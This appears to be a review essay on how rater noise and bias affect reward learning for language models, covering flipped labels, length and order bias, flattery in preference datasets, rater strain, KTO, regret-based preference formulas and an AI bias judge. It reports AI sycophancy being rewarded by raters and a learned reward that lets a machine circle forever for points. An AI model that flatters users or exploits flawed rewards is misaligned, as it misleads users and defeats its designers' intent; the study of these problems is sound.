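With limited data, reversed labels also change how the model ranks answers. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, yet the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes presumably involve close calls, where the recorded choice is nearly random, so they barely affect accuracy. The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the labels.

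The effect carried over to choosing answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then took the answer that each reward model scored highest. As he reversed more labels, the chosen answers got worse according to the model trained on the original labels, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random picks. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

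Wu also reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. He finds this worrying because people are least reliable on close calls, and the three-day retest supports that claim. But his test is harsher than reality, because someone with no preference would get only half of the close calls "wrong".

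### Order and length

Some biases are fairly easy to correct. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), managers scored AI answers to work tasks. The answers appeared in a set order in some rounds and in random order in another. The researchers used the random round to estimate how much an answer's position changed its score, and adjusted the scores from the other rounds accordingly. This works because randomisation makes the answers in each position equally good on average. It also helps that everyone accepts the normative assumption behind the correction, which is that coming first doesn't make an answer better.

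Raters may pick the better answer partly because it is longer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal documents. An AI model had written each document to one of three standards, and when lawyers compared two, they picked the one written to the higher standard 67% of the time. Better documents were usually longer, so in 300 further comparisons the researchers had the weaker document rewritten to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that holds for the whole dataset, lawyers comparing documents of equal length would have picked the better one only about 56% of the time.

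A designer could subtract the effect of length from lawyers' ratings, but it isn't clear how much to subtract. Yang and colleagues point out that a thorough legal analysis covers more exceptions and so tends to be longer. An experiment can measure how strongly length sways lawyers without showing how much of that influence is a mistake.

In the same study, the results depended heavily on how the lawyers were asked to judge the documents. When they compared documents, their combined rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When lawyers from the same group scored documents against a detailed checklist, the correlation was 0.15. A reward model trained on the scores would learn something quite different from one trained on the comparisons. This resembles the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets, but here other experts had written the checklist, and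 the lawyers may not have agreed with it.

### Agreement and flattery

People like AI systems that agree with them. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than more neutral ones and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering system again.

This affects preference data less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets sided with the user.

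| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

If we leave out ties, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. With β = 1, that corresponds to a pull of about 0.36, far weaker than the pull of 2 we assumed for the preselected delivery option. In Community Alignment, the pull is about 0.10.

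Subtracting 0.36 from the score of every agreeable answer would be a mistake, because agreeing is often right. In HH-RLHF, when users made a valid factual claim, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The clearest signs of flattery appear when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morality or the user's relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain part of the difference between datasets, since a visitor to a website may vote for the answer they enjoy, while a rater in a study of people's values may consider what a good answer would be. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the datasets also contain different questions.

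A model of human bias could correct for flattery when someone can check the facts. A rater who rewards an AI for confirming a false date presumably wanted the right date. It is less clear what to do about people who knowingly choose flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI and then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, regardless of which they had tried first. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they more often said that it understood them best. This looks like a fairly stable preference for something other than good advice. More accurate data won't settle whether an AI should satisfy that preference, because that is a question about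 values.

### Raters under strain

Raters may also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who spend long hours on upsetting material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and leave practical advice for later. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences would all drift in the same direction.

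In their example, strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win. This moves an even split to 53%, and the inferred reward by 0.12. Training can magnify such a shift. Language models usually train with a penalty, of strength λ, for straying from their original behaviour, and in the ideal case a shift of Δr in reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

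$$\exp(\Delta r / \lambda)$$

With λ = 0.1, a shift of 0.12 makes the comforting answer's odds more than three times as high.

Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they seem. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

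All of these numbers are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from people who moderate violent and abusive content, and nobody knows how many of them also compare AI answers. They predict that a rater's preference for comforting answers will grow with exposure to distressing material, but only companies with records of individual raters could test this. Their planned pilot study would look for excessive comforting in public models' answers, but they acknowledge that it could not show that strain caused it.

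If the effect is real, a company could estimate it, as it could the bias from answer order. It would give the same comparisons to rested and exhausted raters. Most people would trust the rested raters, but a distressed rater may know better what a distressed user wants to hear, so even correcting toward the rested raters' judgments isn't entirely neutral.

### When there may be nothing to recover

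Ghafouri and colleagues expect the objection that a richer noise model, with separate settings for each rater and question, could account for all of this. They agree that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they argue that such a model can't distinguish this rater from one who has no view or one who is reacting to the wording.

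The answer about Kanye West shows why the distinction matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater picks the cautious answer 90% of the time when thinking about balance and 10% of the time when thinking about directness. If half of the questions bring balance to mind, the rater picks the cautious answer half of the time and appears indifferent. If three quarters do, the rater picks it 70% of the time. Both percentages correctly describe the rater's behaviour, but they depend on the designer's mix of questions, and more data would settle the percentage only for the mix used. The rater has clear views about balance and directness but may never have decided how to weigh them against each other.

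In such cases a designer can still learn something by asking about balance and directness separately, but somebody then has to decide how much weight to give each. Non-attitudes matter less. If a rater doesn't care how an AI replies to "Hello", a wrong reply doesn't harm that rater, although the random scores still take up part of a limited dataset.

Finding out how common each case is would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250. Repeats alone would mainly measure noise, as the three-day retest did. Showing the same people reworded versions of the items would reveal whether their answers reflect one underlying preference or depend on how the question is worded.

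## Attempts to correct for human bias when training language models

Most developers train language models as if raters made only random errors. Some researchers have tried to improve on this by building a more realistic model of people into training, and others by changing how people give ratings. Several of these methods produced better language models, but often for reasons that had little to do with how accurate their assumptions about human psychology were.

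### Prospect theory as a training objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without the separate reward model of ordinary RLHF. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which uses single answers marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparisons. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky because its objective comes from their prospect theory.

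The method scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made it:

$$r = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a copy from before the training started. The score then goes through a value function,

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\eta\,(r - z)) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\eta\,(z - r)) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

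where σ is the logistic function, z is a reference point (roughly the average score of the model's own answers), and η controls how quickly the value levels off. The loss is the average of λ − v over all the answers, with λ_D or λ_U as the λ. Training therefore pushes approved answers above the reference point and disapproved ones below it. With η = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, an approved answer has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.73 when it is 10 above and 0.95 when it is 30 above, so each further gain counts for less.

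The reference point, the levelling off and the separate weights for good and bad outcomes all have counterparts in prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's power curve because it made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting because people never see how likely a model is to give each possible answer.

KTO and Wakker's method both draw on prospect theory, but they make opposite assumptions about loss aversion. Wakker's method treats it as a bias and subtracts it from people's choices to find what they really want. KTO treats the theory's value curve, which includes loss aversion, as a description of what is good for people and trains the model to maximise it. It therefore does not correct for human bias in the way that reward inference would.

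In the original experiments, KTO did as well as DPO or better across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO with the same data. KTO still beat DPO on another model when Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the approved answers and reweighted the rest.

### Whether the psychology explains the gains

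Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the objective one at a time. The table gives scores on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training objective | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO without the levelling off | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, thumbs-down counts double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
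| KTO, thumbs-up counts double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The shape of the curve clearly matters, but the version closest to human loss aversion, in which a thumbs-down counts double, did much worse than the version with no loss aversion. The default is equal weights. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approved answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disapproved ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest more weight on disapproved answers for tasks such as preventing toxic text. They also assume equal weights in their proof that KTO moves the model towards the majority's choice when raters contradict each other.

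The levelling off in KTO's value function probably helps because it limits learning from mislabelled examples, not because it matches how people feel about gains. If an approved answer sits 30 below the reference point, KTO pushes it up with less than a fifth of the force it would apply at the reference point, while DPO pushes hardest on the comparisons that the model gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such an answer may be mislabelled, so KTO avoids learning from some of the noise. This would be useful with noisy labels from any source, human or not, but KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but important.

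Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain without any psychology why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are enough. Let r₊ be the score of an approved answer and r₋ the score of a disapproved one. Then

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{+} - r_{-}) \;<\; -\ln \sigma(r_{+}) - \ln \sigma(-r_{-})$$

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the loss of an ordinary classifier that learns to tell approved answers from disapproved ones. The DPO loss is always smaller, so reducing the classifier's loss lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is tightest if the classifier first subtracts the midpoint between r₊ and r₋ from both scores. In practice, Jung and colleagues subtract the midpoint between the average approved and average disapproved scores, which made their classifier competitive with DPO. They too ended up with a reference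 point, but they derived it from algebra. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly shows that KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, when the model only has to answer yes or no.

Later comparisons were less favourable to KTO. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's HH dataset, it achieved about half of DPO's improvement. When the approved and disapproved answers came from different mixes of tasks, as they would in a real product, KTO failed to improve the smaller of their two models on two of three datasets. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a method that drops the comparison with the earlier copy of the model, which KTO uses for its scores and reference point. The new method beat KTO in all four set-ups on two tests of answer quality, in one case by 44.7% to 33.1%, though the two were close on a third test. *Explicit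 Preference Optimization* (2025) found KTO effective but not the best. Each of these papers was promoting a rival method, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but together the results make it unlikely that prospect theory gave KTO a decisive advantage.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, restore probability weighting. Training usually works better on fresh answers from the current model than on a fixed collection of old ones, and they suggest this is because fresh answers are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to say. Their method trains on old answers, but it regularly updates the reference copy of the model and limits how far each word's probability can move from that copy. With good enough data, this worked as well as training on fresh answers.

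Most of the gain came from updating the reference copy, although both changes were necessary. The method also worked for mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because mathematical reasoning is still expressed in language, which is a human abstraction. But success on a task that no person judges is weak evidence that the method works by matching human perception. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the weighting curve from experiments with money and acknowledge that it may not apply to text. Ethayarajh and colleagues had similarly written that KTO's value function is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". Neither team measured the curves of the people who rated the answers, so these results can't show that a more accurate human model would have done better.

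### What people judge when they compare two clips

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned a more basic assumption. The usual formula for comparing clips of behaviour says that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, R:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the clip's regret, G, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

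$$G = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}}), \qquad P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(G_2 - G_1)$$

where V is the total reward that the best behaviour could still earn from a given position.

Suppose a van is ten steps from its destination and every step has a reward of -1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of -2, so the usual formula predicts that half of people will prefer each. The first clip has a regret of -10 - (-2 - 8) = 0 and the second a regret of -10 - (-2 - 12) = 4, so the regret formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first, as most people surely would. The formulas can also give different results when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Knox and colleagues handle such cases with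 a version of regret that leaves out the effect of chance.

Preferences based on total reward can also fail to identify the goal. If the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the total for every two-step clip would rise by 4, so no preference between clips would change. But the best plan would be to drive around forever and never arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from people who judge by regret, their formula always yields a reward function with the same best plans as the true one.

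They tested both formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online, who had learned how much each object on a map was worth to a delivery van. Measured by average negative log-likelihood, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better, total reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. This means the formulas typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of about 54% and 57%, so neither predicted individual answers well. The regret formula still led to near-perfect driving more often when the machine had only a few dozen preferences to learn from. With several hundred, either formula was enough to produce near-perfect driving.

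In this case, the model that predicted people better also led the machine to learn better. The two models assume people were answering different questions, and neither way of judging is a mistake. Identifying which question people were answering may be easier than deciding which of their answers are biased.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual formula works as well as it does if people really judge by regret. In that case, the machine learns a score for each action that is 0 if the action is the best one available and negative otherwise. Treating these scores as rewards and maximising them still leads to the best behaviour. The main danger is a small error in the scores. If each step around a block scores 0.01 when it should score 0 or less, the machine can score higher by circling forever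 than by reaching its destination. The scores also depend on the map, so if a wall later blocks the best road, the old scores will still favour taking that road.

The wrong human model can therefore be nearly harmless for a particular task even when it leads to wrong estimates of people's rewards. The choice of formula has mattered less for chatbots so far, because raters usually compare single answers, and the two formulas then lead to the same standard training method. It should matter more for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

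### Training people to fit the formula

Developers can also reduce the mismatch between a preference model and human raters by changing how the raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge by whichever formula the preference model assumed. They showed some participants each clip's total reward or regret, and trained others to calculate it themselves. For a third group, they changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to one asking which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

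The table compares each group with participants who received no such guidance.

| Guidance | Target formula | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the machine learn a better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the same task | Total reward | Yes | No, a worse one |
| Training on the same task | Regret | Yes | Yes |
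| Training on a different task | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The groups that saw figures had about 40 people each, but the others had nine or ten. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the last column by eye from charts. Showing the figures is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small.

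The third row matters most for the claim that a better match between model and person improves the inferred values. Training made people's answers fit the total-reward formula much better, yet the machine learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the formula can't identify the goal. For example, paying the van for every step leaves all preferences unchanged. They conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, but their summary table lists this exception.

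Regret was hard to teach. Participants who learned to calculate regret on one task and then had to learn another task reported more trouble concentrating, and their answers fitted the regret formula no better than untrained people's did. But untrained people already judged largely by regret. On the new task, their answers fitted the regret formula better than the trained group's answers fitted total reward.

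Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiments could not test whether participants' own values stayed the same, because every participant was told how many points each outcome was worth. People still forming an opinion may be easier to influence. For example, if a developer teaches raters to look for good decision-making in medical advice, the raters may come to care less about how kindly an answer breaks bad news.

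### An AI judge that looks for bias

Horter and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula but gave every comparison its own β. An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter is then

$$\beta = \sigma(k\,(t - D))$$

where t is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. The reward model learns little from a comparison with a low β. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who sees through the Linda problem still counts fully.

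Suppose four people answer the Linda problem and three get it wrong. With β fixed at 1, the inferred value of the wrong answer is higher than that of the right one by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the judge gives D = 0.9 for the three wrong choices and 0.1 for the right one, then with k = 10 and t = 0.5, β is 0.018 for each wrong choice and 0.982 for the right one. The inferred value of the right answer is then higher by about 3.6.

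Changing a single β shared by everyone could never reverse the shopper's inferred preference between two delivery options. A reversal is possible here because β depends on which answer the rater picked, so the judge in effect helps decide the outcome. But the method only gives a suspect choice less weight and never reverses the choice itself, so if all four people had chosen the wrong answer, the machine would still rank that answer first.

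For their main test, Horter and colleagues used CogBias, a dataset of about 30,000 multiple-choice problems designed to trigger cognitive biases. They reduced each problem to a sound answer and a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often that model gave the sound answer on 2,900 new problems.

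| Biased labels per sound label | Fixed β | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time, so the 1.8% baseline is mostly the result of teaching the model to give biased answers. Compared with the untrained model, the gain from the judge's help was about 25 percentage points, which is still large for data in which three quarters of the labels were wrong. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better than β = 1.

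A second model improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a smaller dataset, BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed values of β, but the test used only 21 problems. Training on BRU also improved the model's resistance to anchoring on CogBias problems from 37.7% to 44.3%, which suggests it learned something more general than answers to particular questions.

### How much the judge had to know

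The gains depended on how well the judge could recognise each bias. Horter and colleagues report that for the 21 biases the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point, so the method left those biases in place but didn't make them worse.

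Horter and colleagues argue that the judge does not have to be perfect. They added random errors to its estimates until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the resulting values of β still favoured sound choices on average. They did not train new models on these values. Random errors are also easier to deal with than shared biases. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up human biases from their training, and a judge that shares the raters' bias will tend to approve the choices it should flag. They expect that recognising a bias is easier for a model than avoiding it, and the results support this for the well-known biases in these datasets.

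For some biases, the judge consistently rated the sound answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues detected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed the judge's estimates where necessary. They also chose k and t by checking which values best separated sound choices from biased ones in a set of labelled problems. Both steps require someone to have already marked the right answers.

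The researchers also simulated the raters' mistakes. Real raters do not all make the same mistake at a fixed rate of three to one, and their errors may not look like textbook cases. The experiment shows that a machine can recover the sound answers when somebody has defined them and a judge can recognise departures from them. In terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the researchers supplied the normative assumption through the answer key, the calibration and the tuning.

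### Questions without an answer key

The assumption is easy to accept for the Linda problem, because anyone who understands the question can check the answer. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer that can be checked this way. Suppose a woman asks whether to keep her late father's restaurant open although it loses money, and a rater prefers an answer that recommends trying for another year to one that recommends closing. An AI judge could attribute this preference to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. But the rater may instead believe that loyalty to the father and the staff is worth some money. The label is the same in both cases, so somebody would have to decide how much loyalty should count before any set of 20 marked examples could calibrate the judge.

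Instead of using an answer key, a developer could show raters the judge's objection and lower β only if they agree that they made a mistake. This would work well for reasoning mistakes, but it assumes that people judge better after hearing an argument than before, and a persuasive AI could talk them out of a sincere view. Developers could also write down which considerations count as errors, so that outsiders could at least dispute the list. If they do neither, the judge will rely on whatever view of loyalty it learned in training, partly from earlier raters.

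Horter and colleagues recognise this danger. They assume that a bias can hide people's true preferences, and they admit that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. But they say their method reinterprets people's choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who are short of time, but that a language model doesn't have the same limits and should not pass the shortcuts on to people who may accept its advice without question.

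This is a good defence for errors of logic and probability, which most raters would probably welcome having corrected. It is less convincing when people disagree about whether a bias is an error, as with the higher price people put on a mug they already own. The reply also describes a limit that the method does not enforce. The judge produces a probability for any comparison it reads, including one about a family restaurant, without checking whether an experiment has covered that situation.
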